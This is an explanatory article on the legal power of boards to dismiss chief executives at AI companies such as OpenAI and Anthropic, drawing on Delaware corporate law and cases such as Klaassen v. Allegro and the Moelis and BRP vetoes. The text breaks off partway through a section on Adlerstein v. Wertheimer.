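# Board power to remove chief executives at AI labs

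## What it means to dismiss a chief executive

A chief executive runs a corporation from day to day. In most corporations, the board of directors, a small group that governs by vote, appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, this power is one of the few direct checks on the chief executive. Its strength depends on whether a majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive today, without warning, and keep the decision from being reversed.

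A board may have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to make the dismissal last. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he returned within days after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. In a January 2024 review, the law firm Foley & Lardner concluded that the board had the legal power to dismiss him but that Altman, with over 90% of the staff behind him, had "the real power". The issue returned in November 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, became a publicly traded company. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who at Anthropic can say no when commercial interests conflict with the company's stated mission.

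### Officer, director and employee

One person can hold three positions at a company, and losing one does not automatically mean losing the others.

The chief executive is the most senior of a corporation's officers, the people it appoints to run it. The board normally chooses and removes officers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* leaves how officers are chosen and how long they serve to the company's bylaws or its board. An officer serves until a successor takes over, or until the officer resigns or is removed.

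A director is a voting member of the board. Stockholders elect directors, and under the same statute the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove them, but other directors ordinarily cannot. A chief executive who is also a director may therefore keep their board seat and vote after the board dismisses them. Some companies prevent this by contract. At Westech Capital, a Delaware company whose leadership dispute went to court, certain stockholders had signed a voting agreement that gave the chief executive a board seat. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) recounts that if the chief executive left office for any reason, those stockholders had to vote their shares to remove that person from the board and give the seat to the successor.

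An employee has a contract with the company that covers matters such as salary, notice and severance pay. To dismiss an employee, the company ends that contract. When the employee is the chief executive, the board usually makes that decision on the company's behalf.

Altman lost his job as chief executive and his board seat in a single announcement, in which OpenAI (2023) stated that he would "depart as CEO and leave the board of directors". The same announcement removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and his name was missing from the list of remaining directors. He was to stay on as president and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned in solidarity with Altman. Companies also list the posts separately when a chief executive leaves by choice. In November 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced that Jensen Huang had resigned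 as president, as chief executive and as a member of the board.

### With or without cause

Only removal for cause requires proof of misconduct or failure. Delaware's statute does not require cause to remove an officer, and bylaws often provide, in a stock phrase, that the board may remove any officer at any time, "with or without cause".

The Delaware Code also generally lets stockholders remove directors without cause, but it makes exceptions. If a company divides its directors into two or three classes whose terms end in different years, stockholders can remove them only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Another exception applies to companies with cumulative voting, which lets a stockholder cast all their votes for one candidate. In those companies, a minority large enough to elect a director can also block that director's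 removal without cause. If a chief executive sits on a board with staggered terms, removing them as chief executive can therefore be much easier than removing them as a director.

A board that can dismiss a chief executive without cause may still publish a reason. OpenAI's directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Employees and investors cared a good deal whether that was true and serious enough to justify dismissal, but the validity of the vote did not depend on it, because Delaware's statute did not require the directors to prove anything. Cause tends to matter more for severance pay. Executives' contracts commonly promise severance to someone dismissed without cause and withhold it from someone dismissed for misconduct, so a company may owe it even when the removal is valid.

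### Meeting notice and notice of termination

Dismissing a chief executive "without warning" could mean that the directors had no warning of the vote or that the chief executive had no warning of the dismissal, and different rules govern the two cases.

Meeting notice is the advance notice that directors must receive of a board meeting. For a new corporation's organising meeting, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires at least two days' notice to each director, stating the time, place and purposes. Directors who attend or waive notice need not receive it. Companies usually set the notice period for later meetings in their bylaws. The rule protects people in their role as directors, which matters when the chief executive also sits on the board.

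Directors can act without meeting by signing a written consent, but Delaware law requires every director to sign, and a chief executive with a board seat is unlikely to sign their own dismissal. A contested dismissal therefore normally needs a meeting, and a dispute over whether the dismissal is valid can depend on who knew of that meeting and when.

Notice of termination is any warning period that an employment contract or employment law gives a dismissed person. A chief executive is entitled to it as an employee, whether or not they are also a director. In English law, *Part IX Termination of employment* of the Employment Rights Act 1996 sets the minimum. An employee with at least a month's service gets one week, and from two years of service the minimum is a week for each full year, up to twelve. A chief executive with seven years' service would therefore be due seven weeks, unless the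 contract promised more. The employee can waive the notice period or accept pay in place of it, so a board can end a chief executive's authority immediately while the company pays for the weeks that follow.

In a boardroom vote, "summary dismissal" means removal from office that takes effect at once, without warning to the person removed. English employment law uses the phrase more narrowly. The UK government's guidance, *Dismissing staff*, defines it as dismissing someone instantly, without notice or pay in lieu, usually for gross misconduct such as theft, fraud or violence. The employer must still follow a fair procedure, and a tribunal judging whether it acted reasonably would consider whether it investigated properly, listened to the employee and offered an appeal. A board that had only lost confidence in its chief executive could remove them from office at once, but the company would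 ordinarily still owe them notice or pay if they were employed under English law.

### Which document prevails

The rules for dismissing a chief executive can sit in several documents, and these do not carry equal weight. In a Delaware corporation the order runs as follows:

1. The statute comes first. No document that a company writes for itself can override the mandatory parts of state law.
2. The certificate of incorporation, which the founders file with the state, may contain any provision on running the company that is not contrary to state law. The statute gives the board the job of managing the company, and looks to the certificate for any arrangement that hands that job to somebody else.
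3. The bylaws are the corporation's internal rules on meetings, votes, directors and officers. They must be consistent with both the law and the certificate.
4. A board resolution is a formal decision of the directors. It can set officers' titles and duties, provided that it does not conflict with the bylaws.
5. A contract, such as the chief executive's employment agreement, binds the company but does not rewrite the rules above it. If a board dismisses someone in breach of contract, the usual consequence is a claim for money.

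The ranking can change how many votes a dismissal needs. On a board of six, the statute's default quorum (the number of directors who must be present for a vote to count) is a majority of the whole board, or four. A majority of those present can then act for the board, so three votes are enough at a meeting of four. The bylaws can require a supermajority, a larger share such as two-thirds. They can also lower the quorum to as little as a third of the board, in which case two of the six directors could hold a valid meeting and, if they agreed, bind the company. The certificate can rule out the lower quorum or itself require more votes, and a bylaw that conflicts with it has no force, so the bylaws alone may not show how many votes are needed.

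John Gorman, Westech's majority stockholder, amended the bylaws so that stockholders as well as the board could remove any officer, and the board had to "immediately implement" the stockholders' decision. He then used the new bylaw to replace the chief executive, Gary Salamone, with himself. In July 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, held the bylaw invalid and the removal void. According to Richards, Layton & Finger, Gorman argued that the statute lets bylaws determine how officers are chosen, but the court answered that choosing officers and filling vacancies are different from removing them. The court also objected that the bylaw could force directors to act against their legal duties to the company. A majority stockholder in Gorman's position therefore has to remove a chief executive through the board, changing its members if necessary.

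OpenAI's Charter is a mission statement from 2018, although lawyers often use "charter" to mean a certificate of incorporation. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, attached it to written testimony for the US House of Representatives that April and described it as governing how the organisation approaches its mission (Clark, 2018). In it OpenAI commits itself to broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions, and declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Neither the Charter nor *Our principles*, a newer statement that Altman (2026) published in April of that year, contains a procedure for removing anyone.

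The Charter had some legal relevance in 2023. OpenAI's commercial arm was then a partnership, and its investor documents put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. That priority could bear on a board's reasons for dismissing a chief executive, but the statute, the certificate and the bylaws governed how the directors could do it.

### Three kinds of organisation

The discussion so far assumes that somebody elects the board. Who elects it depends on the kind of organisation, and so does the chance that a dismissal won't be reversed.

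In a nonprofit without shares, members take the place of stockholders. Delaware has no separate nonprofit statute and applies most of its ordinary corporation law to nonprofits. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) notes that the founding documents of Delaware charities typically make the directors the members. If the documents don't specify members, the members are whoever elects the directors, usually the sitting board. A majority of such a self-electing board can remove a fellow director as well as an officer, which fits Foley & Lardner's conclusion that OpenAI's board had the power to remove Altman as both chief executive and director. No owner can vote the board out afterwards. The state attorney general can intervene to protect the charity's purposes, though Aprill and colleagues call Delaware "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits.

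Lawyers disagree about whose interests a board of this kind may put first. Foley & Lardner doubted that OpenAI's directors could favour "all of humanity" to the exclusion of investors and employees. Aprill and colleagues argued that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. OpenAI's documents support their reading, because the investors had signed agreements that put those purposes ahead of profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Altman is a member of the Foundation's board.

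A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI Group has been one since October 2025, and Anthropic is another. Anthropic's purpose, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". Directors of such a company may consider the public interest when they vote on a chief executive, but the public has no vote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders, which is why the company added a separate body of trustees.

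A controlling stockholder is a person or group who can decide who sits on a company's board. Delaware's definition, written for rules on conflicts of interest, covers anyone who has a majority of the votes in director elections or the right to choose a majority of the board. It also covers a holder of at least a third of the votes who has managerial authority and, in practice, the same power as a majority holder. If the controlling stockholder is also the chief executive, the board can dismiss the person who can dismiss the board. Eldon Klaassen tried to use that position at Allegro Development, a Delaware company whose board had removed him as chief executive. According to the judge's opinion in *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), he asked the court to declare that he still held the post, and maintained that, as holder of a majority of the votes, he had removed two directors by written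 consent and filled their seats.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Stokel-Walker reports that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. The trust, however, has the authority to appoint a majority of the directors. In most companies, a holder of 50.1% of the votes could replace the board and, through it, the chief executive. But where a Delaware certificate gives one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, only holders of that class can vote to remove them without cause.

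## The default rule: a chief executive serves at the board's pleasure

In a Delaware corporation, the board has the power to dismiss the chief executive, no matter who elected the directors. By default, the chief executive serves "at the pleasure of the board", which means they have no right to the post for any fixed time and the board can dismiss them whenever enough directors vote to do so. A company can make dismissal harder through its certificate or bylaws and, since August 2024, through a contract that gives a stockholder a veto.

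### The rule in the Delaware statute

A Delaware board's power to remove the chief executive follows from several provisions of the Delaware Code read together, though no single sentence in the state's corporation statute expressly grants it.

Section 141(a) gives the board authority to manage the company or direct its management. In *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (2024), Travis Laster, the Court of Chancery judge who had earlier decided Klaassen's case, explained that most boards direct management by appointing the officers who run the company, approving goals and monitoring results. Judges and scholars therefore often describe hiring, monitoring and firing the chief executive as "a board's most important task".

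Section 142(b) leaves officers' selection and terms to the bylaws or the board, but it does not specify who can remove an officer or on what grounds. Bylaws usually specify both. The bylaws of BRP Group, the insurance company in Laster's case, let the board remove any officer without cause.

Under section 142(e), the bylaws also determine who fills the vacancy, and the board fills it if the bylaws don't specify. The board can therefore dismiss one chief executive and appoint another at the same meeting. A board with no successor ready can still remove the chief executive, because under section 142(d) a failure to elect officers does not dissolve or otherwise affect the corporation.

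Section 141(b) requires a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, unless the certificate or bylaws require more. The board can also delegate the decision, because Section 141(c) lets it give a committee of one or more directors almost any of its management powers. The exceptions for modern corporations cover bylaw changes and most matters that need stockholder approval, but not the dismissal of an officer. A committee that excludes the chief executive could therefore dismiss them if the board had given it that authority.

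Under section 141(k), stockholders decide whether to remove the chief executive as a director, but a company can arrange the departure in advance. Section 141(b) allows a director's resignation to take effect when a specified event happens, so a new chief executive could sign a resignation from the board on the day of appointment, to take effect on leaving office. The statute expressly allows such a resignation to be irrevocable only when it depends on losing a re-election vote, so a chief executive who expected to be dismissed might try to withdraw it.

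### Nonprofits, other states and England

Section 114 extends most of Delaware's corporation law to nonprofits without shares, and section 141(j) does the same for the rules on boards. A nonprofit's directors therefore have the same power over its chief executive as a company's directors, and exercise it by the same vote, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

Unlike a company's certificate, a nonprofit's can set a quorum below one-third of the board and arrange the corporation's management differently from the rest of section 141. On a board of nine, a company's quorum must be at least three. A nonprofit's certificate could set it at two, and two directors who agreed could then dismiss the chief executive.

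California states the default more directly in section 5213 of its Corporations Code, which covers nonprofit public benefit corporations. These are charities, unlike the for-profit public benefit corporations described earlier. Unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise, the board chooses the officers and they serve at its pleasure, subject to any rights under an employment contract.

In New York, a board's power to remove an officer depends on who elected the officer. Under section 714 of the state's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, the board can remove an officer it elected or appointed, with or without cause. If the members elected the officer, only they can remove the officer, although the board can suspend the officer's authority for cause. The state attorney general can also ask a court to remove an officer for cause, even a chief executive whom the board supports. Under either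 state's rule, a removed officer keeps any contractual claims.

English company law leaves the chief executive's appointment largely to the company's articles, which normally let the directors delegate their powers to a managing director and take them back. Separately, section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders remove a director from the board by a simple majority of votes before the director's term ends, whatever the director's contract provides. The proposers must give the company 28 days' notice, and the director can address the meeting. English law has no equivalent of the Delaware rule that protects directors with staggered terms from removal without cause. However, a company's articles can weaken the shareholders' power. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), the House of Lords upheld a provision that tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove him. A director removed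 under section 168 keeps any claim to compensation.

### What an employment contract changes

A dismissed chief executive can argue that the board never validly removed them, perhaps because too few directors voted. If that is right, they still hold the office, and section 225 of the Delaware statute offers a fast procedure for deciding who does. They can also argue that the removal broke their employment contract. Courts do not ordinarily force an employer to keep someone in a job that depends on personal trust, so a chief executive who wins on this ground normally receives money rather than getting the job back.

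In a hypothetical example, a chief executive earns a salary of $1 million and a bonus of $500,000 a year. Her contract promises two years' salary and bonus, plus $3 million in shares, if the company dismisses her without cause. The directors lose confidence in her and vote to remove her. She loses her authority that day, and the company owes her $3 million in pay and $3 million in shares. If the directors could prove misconduct that met the contract's definition of cause, the company would owe her only what she had already earned.

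Suppose instead that the contract has three years left to run, allows dismissal only for cause and contains no severance clause. The directors can still remove her without cause, but the company would be breaking the contract. Her claim starts at three years' pay, or $4.5 million. Courts usually subtract what a dismissed employee earns elsewhere, or could reasonably have earned. If she takes a job at $1 million a year for the last two of those years, the claim falls to $2.5 million.

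A guide for founders that JD Supra published after Altman's dismissal recommends both for-cause clauses and severance. It notes that most employment agreements are "at will", meaning that either side can end them at any time for any reason. The guide says a for-cause clause protects a founder from losing the job over a difference in strategy. This overstates the protection if it means that the founder stays in office, because a board without cause can usually still remove the founder and leave the company to pay. The guide also says severance can deter a board from acting at all, but the deterrent effect depends on the company's size. The $6 million in the example might do serious financial harm to a small charity, but it is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the $86 billion valuation at which OpenAI was preparing a share sale when its board dismissed Altman.

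Very large payouts raise the question of whether a board has in effect given up its power to dismiss. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a stockholder challenged a contract that promised the chief executive of DSC Communications substantial payments if he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably with his work. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had not abdicated their authority. A business decision may limit a board's later freedom, and an independent, informed board may decide that an executive is worth the money.

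Since 2024, section 122(5) of the Delaware Code has made any contract that empowers an officer to act for the corporation subject to section 141(a), where that section applies. An employment agreement that put a chief executive beyond the board's direction would therefore still conflict with section 141(a).

### Voting thresholds, certificates and bylaws

The simplest way to protect a chief executive is to require more directors to vote for dismissal. On a board of nine, the default quorum is five, so three votes are enough when only five directors attend. Requiring two-thirds of the directors present would raise that minimum to four, and requiring two-thirds of all directors in office would raise it to six, however many attend.

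A certificate can also give directors unequal votes. Under section 141(d), one director may have several votes, and every reference in the statute to a majority of directors then means a majority of their votes. If the chief executive had five votes on a board of five and the other directors had one each, the chief executive would hold five of the nine votes, and the other four could not dismiss the chief executive even if they all agreed. The statute requires this arrangement to be in the certificate, where investors can find it.

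Courts have been stricter about bylaws that make it hard for stockholders to remove directors. These bylaws affect chief executives indirectly, because stockholders who want a new chief executive may first need a new board. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017) recounts that in 2009 the board of Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, adopted a bylaw that let stockholders remove directors only for cause and only by a two-thirds vote. After a 2015 ruling in a case involving VAALCO Energy, the board dropped the cause requirement but kept the two-thirds vote. The Court of Chancery struck that down too in *Frechter v. Zier* in January 2017. K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Decision, Invalidating Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw, Has Broad Implications* (2017) attributes the result to section 141(k), which gives the power of removal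 to holders of a majority of the votes. A bylaw therefore cannot require a two-thirds stockholder vote to remove a director, though it can require two-thirds of the directors to dismiss a chief executive.

Laster cites *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network*, a 2000 decision in which the Court of Chancery held that even a certificate could not give directors permanent tenure or restrict their removal in ways inconsistent with section 141(k). Founders can bargain for extra votes on the board, but not for a seat from which stockholders can never remove them.

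*Gorman v. Salamone*, the Westech case, concerned the opposite problem, a bylaw that made dismissal too easy by letting stockholders do it themselves. The court objected partly because the rule was in the bylaws. Stockholders may not manage a company directly unless the statute or the certificate specifically authorises it, so a similar provision in Westech's certificate would have had a better chance. Stockholders can often amend bylaws without the directors' help, but section 242 requires the board to approve a change to the certificate before stockholders vote on it, so Gorman would have needed the cooperation of the directors whose authority he wanted to bypass.

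### Stockholder vetoes in court

Founders who take a company public often sell most of their shares but want to keep control. Some have kept it through contracts with the company that require the board to get the founder's approval before making major decisions. Between 2024 and 2026, Delaware's courts and legislature disagreed about whether such a contract can cover dismissing the chief executive.

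The first major ruling concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. Ken Moelis held 96.8% of the votes when he took it public in 2014, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A separate agreement required the board to seek his approval for major decisions. The West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund, a stockholder, sued in March 2023. In February 2024 Laster held that eighteen of the approval requirements violated section 141(a) because they took away decisions that the statute assigns to the board.

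Three months later he applied the same reasoning to a veto over firing a chief executive. Lowry Baldwin had founded the insurance business behind BRP Group with his son Trevor and two partners. When BRP went public in October 2019, the original owners held about 70% of the votes. Their agreement with BRP required their advance approval for twelve kinds of decision, including "any hiring, termination, or replacement" of the chief executive, and lasted until they held less than 10% of the shares. Lowry controlled the approvals through a voting agreement. By the time a stockholder, Ruby Wagner, sued in February 2023, the group held only 23% of the votes. Trevor was chief executive, and the board could not dismiss him without his father's written permission.

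Laster applied the test from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1950s case. Under that test, a governance contract is invalid if it removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment on management matters. BRP argued that Lowry had only a right of consent, which left the board free to decide first. Laster answered that a board needing someone else's approval for every proposal is in the position of a management team reporting to a board.

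BRP also argued that the directors could dismiss Trevor anyway and let the company pay damages, which lawyers call efficient breach. A board can do that when a chief executive has only an employment contract, but Lowry's contract stated that any breach would cause irreparable harm and entitled him to specific performance, an order that the company do what it had promised. Laster expected a court to block the dismissal at once and later to enforce the veto permanently. Directors who defied the order could be in contempt of court. They also could not rely on their duties to stockholders, because Delaware law gives directors no "Houdini-like powers" to escape a valid contract.

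During the lawsuit, Lowry agreed to approve any action that all eight independent directors supported. With that change, Laster found the veto valid under section 141(a), because it restricted the board's procedure and no longer the substance of its decisions. He still held it invalid under section 142, which leaves the selection of officers to the bylaws and the board, because neither BRP's certificate nor its bylaws gave an outsider any say in dismissing officers.

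Both decisions were overturned on appeal on grounds of timing. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss reported in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (2026). It held that the disputed terms were at most voidable, meaning effective until successfully challenged. Laster had treated them as void, which left them open to challenge regardless of delay. The distinction decided the case because a court can reject a challenge to a voidable act under the doctrine of laches. That doctrine bars claimants who wait unreasonably long, and the pension fund had waited almost nine years.

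The Delaware Supreme Court rejected Wagner's claim for the same reason in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner*, an order of 7 May 2026. Wagner conceded that she had sued too late to challenge the terms as written. She argued that she could still challenge how BRP had applied them, but her complaint did not allege that anyone had ever used the veto. The court reversed the judgment and sent back only the question of her lawyers' fees.

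Neither appeal settled whether a veto over dismissing the chief executive violates the sections Laster relied on. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026), Laster noted that the Supreme Court had declined to rule on section 141(a) in Moelis. The court had concluded that the company could have lawfully reached the same result through its certificate. His analysis of why a veto deprives a board of its power is therefore still informative, but it no longer supports a judgment against either company.

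### What section 122(18) allows

The legislature had meanwhile changed the law. Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, allows a corporation to make governance contracts with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The company can promise not to take specified actions, or to take them only with a named person's consent. It can also promise that its directors will act in a particular way. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return, which can be as little as the stockholder's promise to do or not do something. The amendment did not apply to lawsuits already pending, so the Moelis and BRP cases continued under the old law.

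The main limit is that a contract term is unenforceable against the corporation if it conflicts with the company's certificate or would have been unlawful in a certificate. Under the statute, a term does not fail merely because some provision gives the board the power in question. The board's power over dismissals therefore does not by itself invalidate a promise never to dismiss the chief executive without the founder's consent. A promise that the founder will remain a director for life would probably fail, because *Rohe* rules it out even in a certificate.

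Laster reads the amendment as broadly validating terms like those in the Moelis and BRP agreements. On that reading, a board can now give a founder a veto over the chief executive's dismissal without asking the other stockholders. The founder could also be the chief executive, as long as the company makes the promise to them as a stockholder. This veto could be far more valuable to a founder than a for-cause clause in an employment contract, because the clause makes dismissal expensive, whereas a court can enforce the veto by ordering the company not to dismiss the chief executive.

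Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* notes that stockholders can still challenge actions under such an agreement as breaches of fiduciary duty. Laster's BRP opinion suggests that this would rarely help directors who wanted to dismiss someone. A veto holder who acted out of spite or tried to extract an unrelated benefit might lose in court, but one who honestly believed that the chief executive was the best person for the job would probably win, even if every director disagreed.

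A contract that gives owners a veto can also let the board override it. Mark and Robyn Jones, the founders of Goosehead Insurance, and the other original owners had a similar veto over dismissing the chief executive and other senior officers. Goosehead's share price fell more than 21% in a day in September 2022, after the company appointed the couple's thirty-year-old son as chief financial officer. A stockholder then sued. Under the settlement, which Laster approved in June 2026, the board no longer needed the owners' consent to hire, dismiss or replace these officers, but it still needed consent for decisions on pay and benefits. The settlement also let the board override the remaining vetoes if the directors reasonably determined that their legal duties required it, though the owners could dispute that determination in court.

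### How courts review the decision

Directors who have the votes and face no veto must still observe their fiduciary duties, which the law imposes on people who manage something on behalf of others. Foley & Lardner describes a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves of the important facts before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Both apply to nonprofits. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court measured the duties of nonprofit directors by the standards developed for business corporations.

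Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the corporation. A challenger must rebut that presumption before a court will examine the merits of the decision. To show a breach of the duty of care, the challenger must prove gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. A board can therefore dismiss a successful chief executive over strategy or because directors no longer trust them, without persuading a judge that it was right.

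Directors are in a stronger position if they have kept documents and taken legal advice. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on carefully chosen outside experts. According to Foley & Lardner, Delaware courts also look favourably on extensive consultation with independent advisers.

The firm thought OpenAI's announcement of a "deliberative review process" was meant to show that the directors had met their duty of care in dismissing Altman. It doubted that they had, citing, among other things, Brockman's exclusion from the deliberations and the board's apparent disregard for the pending share sale. No court had ruled on the point when the firm wrote in January 2024. The firm criticized the directors' foresight as much as their knowledge about Altman, and poor foresight alone would not normally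 amount to gross negligence.

A challenge based on loyalty is more serious, because directors who act for personal advantage lose the benefit of the presumption. Foley & Lardner saw no sign that any OpenAI director stood to gain financially, but it raised the hypothetical possibility that the directors might have acted mainly to keep their seats. That argument would have some force if directors dismissed a chief executive who was about to replace several of them.

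Even if the directors are proven to have breached their duty, the dismissal is ordinarily voidable rather than void from the outset, so the chief executive is out of office unless a court sets it aside. In a company, a stockholder can bring that case, but in a nonprofit whose directors are its only members, the attorney general may be the only person outside the board with both the standing and the resources to sue.

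## When a surprise vote is valid

A board with enough votes to dismiss its chief executive can still lose in court because of how it held the vote. Delaware judges ask whether the directors followed the statute, the certificate and the bylaws, and then whether they acted fairly. Montgomery-Reeves (2021) noted in *Bäcker v. Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P.* that the state's courts have repeatedly set aside formally valid votes because some directors had deceived a colleague. Directors may often keep a planned dismissal secret, but a court can set aside the vote if they lie about it.

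### Regular and special meetings

A board fixes the dates of its regular meetings in advance, while a special meeting is called by someone with authority under the bylaws. In Delaware, directors need no notice of a regular meeting, and Jacobs (2014), in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al*, reasoned that they therefore need no notice of its agenda either. Unless the bylaws provide otherwise, a director need not tell the chief executive before proposing their dismissal at a regular meeting.

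Every director must receive notice of a special meeting. Bylaws usually specify how, as OpenAI's did in 2016. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) traces the rule to *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co.*, a 1915 Delaware decision. The court in *Lippman* presumed that an absent director might have argued against the proposal and persuaded the majority, so the directors who met could not defend their vote by arguing that they would have won anyway.

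The notice must state the meeting's purpose if the certificate or bylaws require it. If they don't, the law is less clear. In 2002 the Court of Chancery found no general duty to list the agenda, but Laster reads the Delaware Supreme Court's more recent decisions as requiring meaningful notice of what a special meeting will consider. A notice that lists some topics but omits the dismissal is especially risky, because a partial list can mislead.

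The board of Altumind, an IT services company, removed two of its five directors from their posts as officers, including a co-chief executive. According to Mondaq's *Bait and Switch Board Meetings*, the Court of Chancery found the notice of the meeting misleading. In Laster's summary of the October 2025 decision, the agenda did not mention removing anyone and instead proposed to discuss expanding the duties of one of the two officers.

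### Attendance and quorum

Under section 229 of the Delaware statute, a director who attends a meeting waives notice of it, unless they attend expressly to object at the start that the meeting was not lawfully called. A director can also waive notice in writing, before or after the meeting.

A director who leaves a surprise meeting in protest may not invalidate its vote. In a 1983 case involving a Pepsi-Cola bottler, the president of Woodlawn Canners called an immediate special meeting on the day of the annual stockholder meeting, when every director was there. One director, Welch, objected and left, and the others voted to buy back the shares held by the company he represented. The court upheld the vote. Welch knew the business and the dispute, had two lawyers with him, and could have stayed to argue.

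Directors cannot avoid notice by refusing to receive it, but a court can invalidate a meeting if other directors tricked them into staying away. In *Schroder v. Scotten, Dillon Co.* (1972), a director refused two registered letters announcing a special meeting, and the court would not let him claim he had received no notice. The court still invalidated the meeting because the chairman had told him it would be postponed.

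Directors count toward a quorum if they attend in person or by telephone or video, but a Delaware director cannot send a proxy. The default quorum is a majority of all board seats, including vacant ones, so resignations can give one director the power to prevent a meeting. At QLess, a queue-management software company, two of the five seats were empty in November 2019. The founder, Alex Bäcker, and his father held two of the three remaining votes, but a quorum was three, so they needed the third director, Jeff Anderson, to join the call.

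Courts therefore look closely at how directors obtained a quorum. In *Trendley v. Illinois Traction Co.*, a 1912 Missouri case, directors tried to force a meeting at which they would have the majority by bursting into a colleague's office while he was working. Laster explains that Delaware judges later distinguished Welch's case from this one because Welch had been prepared for the discussion and the Missouri director had not.

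### Deciding by signature

Under section 141(f), directors can act by written consent only if all of them sign. Section 228 lets stockholders act by written consent if the signers hold enough votes to pass the measure at a meeting where every share was present and voted. They need not warn the other stockholders, but the company must promptly tell those who did not sign. The same rule applies to the members of a nonprofit. A certificate of incorporation can remove this power, and the certificates of many listed companies do.

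The difference favours whoever controls the stockholder vote. Suppose a chief executive sits on a board of five and the other four directors want to dismiss her. They have to hold a meeting. If she holds 51% of the votes and no special class rights or staggered terms apply, she can replace all four by signing a document on her own. If she learned of the plan, she could therefore remove them before they voted.

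In a nonprofit whose directors are also its only members, the rule for members can help the board remove a chief executive who is also a director. Suppose four of the five directors want to dismiss the fifth, who is the chief executive. Unless the founding documents prevent it, the four can sign a consent as members that removes her from the board. They are then the whole board and can sign a second, unanimous consent as directors that removes her as chief executive. The wording of the statute would not require them to hold a meeting or warn her, though she could still argue in court that they had treated her unfairly.

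### Klaassen and the misleading email

Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, which sold software for energy trading, in 1984 and ran it for the next 28 years. Outside investors put in $40 million in 2007 and 2008, but revenue in 2010 was less than $35 million, far short of the $85 million Allegro had projected. By mid-October 2012 the other four directors had agreed to replace Klaassen with one of themselves, Raymond Hood, at the next regular meeting. They held two calls to prepare and asked lawyers to draft the resolution. They didn't tell Klaassen, because he still had access to Allegro's bank accounts, intellectual property and employees.

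The directors also misled Klaassen. Before the meeting on 1 November, Hood emailed him to ask whether Allegro's general counsel could attend to discuss the investors' right to cash out their shares. Hood later admitted that this reason was false, and that the directors wanted the lawyer there to carry out the dismissal. Towards the end of the meeting, they asked Klaassen to leave the room and confirmed their decision. They then called him back and voted, and Klaassen abstained.

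Klaassen sued seven months later and lost, first in the Court of Chancery and then, in March 2014, in the Delaware Supreme Court. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the preparatory calls were special meetings held without notice. The directors had discussed the dismissal on those calls but took no official action until they voted on 1 November.

The Supreme Court held that a vote tainted by unfairness is at most voidable, so the person who complains can lose the right to challenge it. It overruled earlier decisions to the extent that they treated such votes as void. The court did not decide whether the email was serious enough to invalidate the vote. The Court of Chancery had found that the email did not affect Klaassen's decision to attend.

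Klaassen had lost his right to challenge the vote through acquiescence, which means accepting an act by one's conduct. Someone who knows their rights and the material facts acquiesces if they:

- remain inactive for a considerable time
- freely do something that amounts to recognising the act
- behave in a way that is inconsistent with challenging it later and leads the other side to believe that they have approved it.

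Executives can acquiesce in their dismissal without intending to approve it. After his dismissal, Klaassen helped Hood take over, commented on Hood's employment contract, and negotiated a consulting agreement under which he would report to the chief executive.

Klaassen had also signed a written consent removing Hood from the audit committee because Allegro's employees could not sit on it. The consent needed every director's signature, including Klaassen's, and the court treated it as a formal acknowledgement that Hood had succeeded him. A chief executive who wants to contest a dismissal should therefore object promptly and avoid signing anything that describes someone else as chief executive.

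### Adlerstein and the hidden plan

Klaassen also relied on a group of cases about chief executives who could have stopped their dismissal if they had known in time. The clearest is *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer*, which the Court of Chancery decided in January 2002. Adlerstein was the founder and chief executive of SpectruMedix and held more than 70% of its votes. The other two directors were independent.

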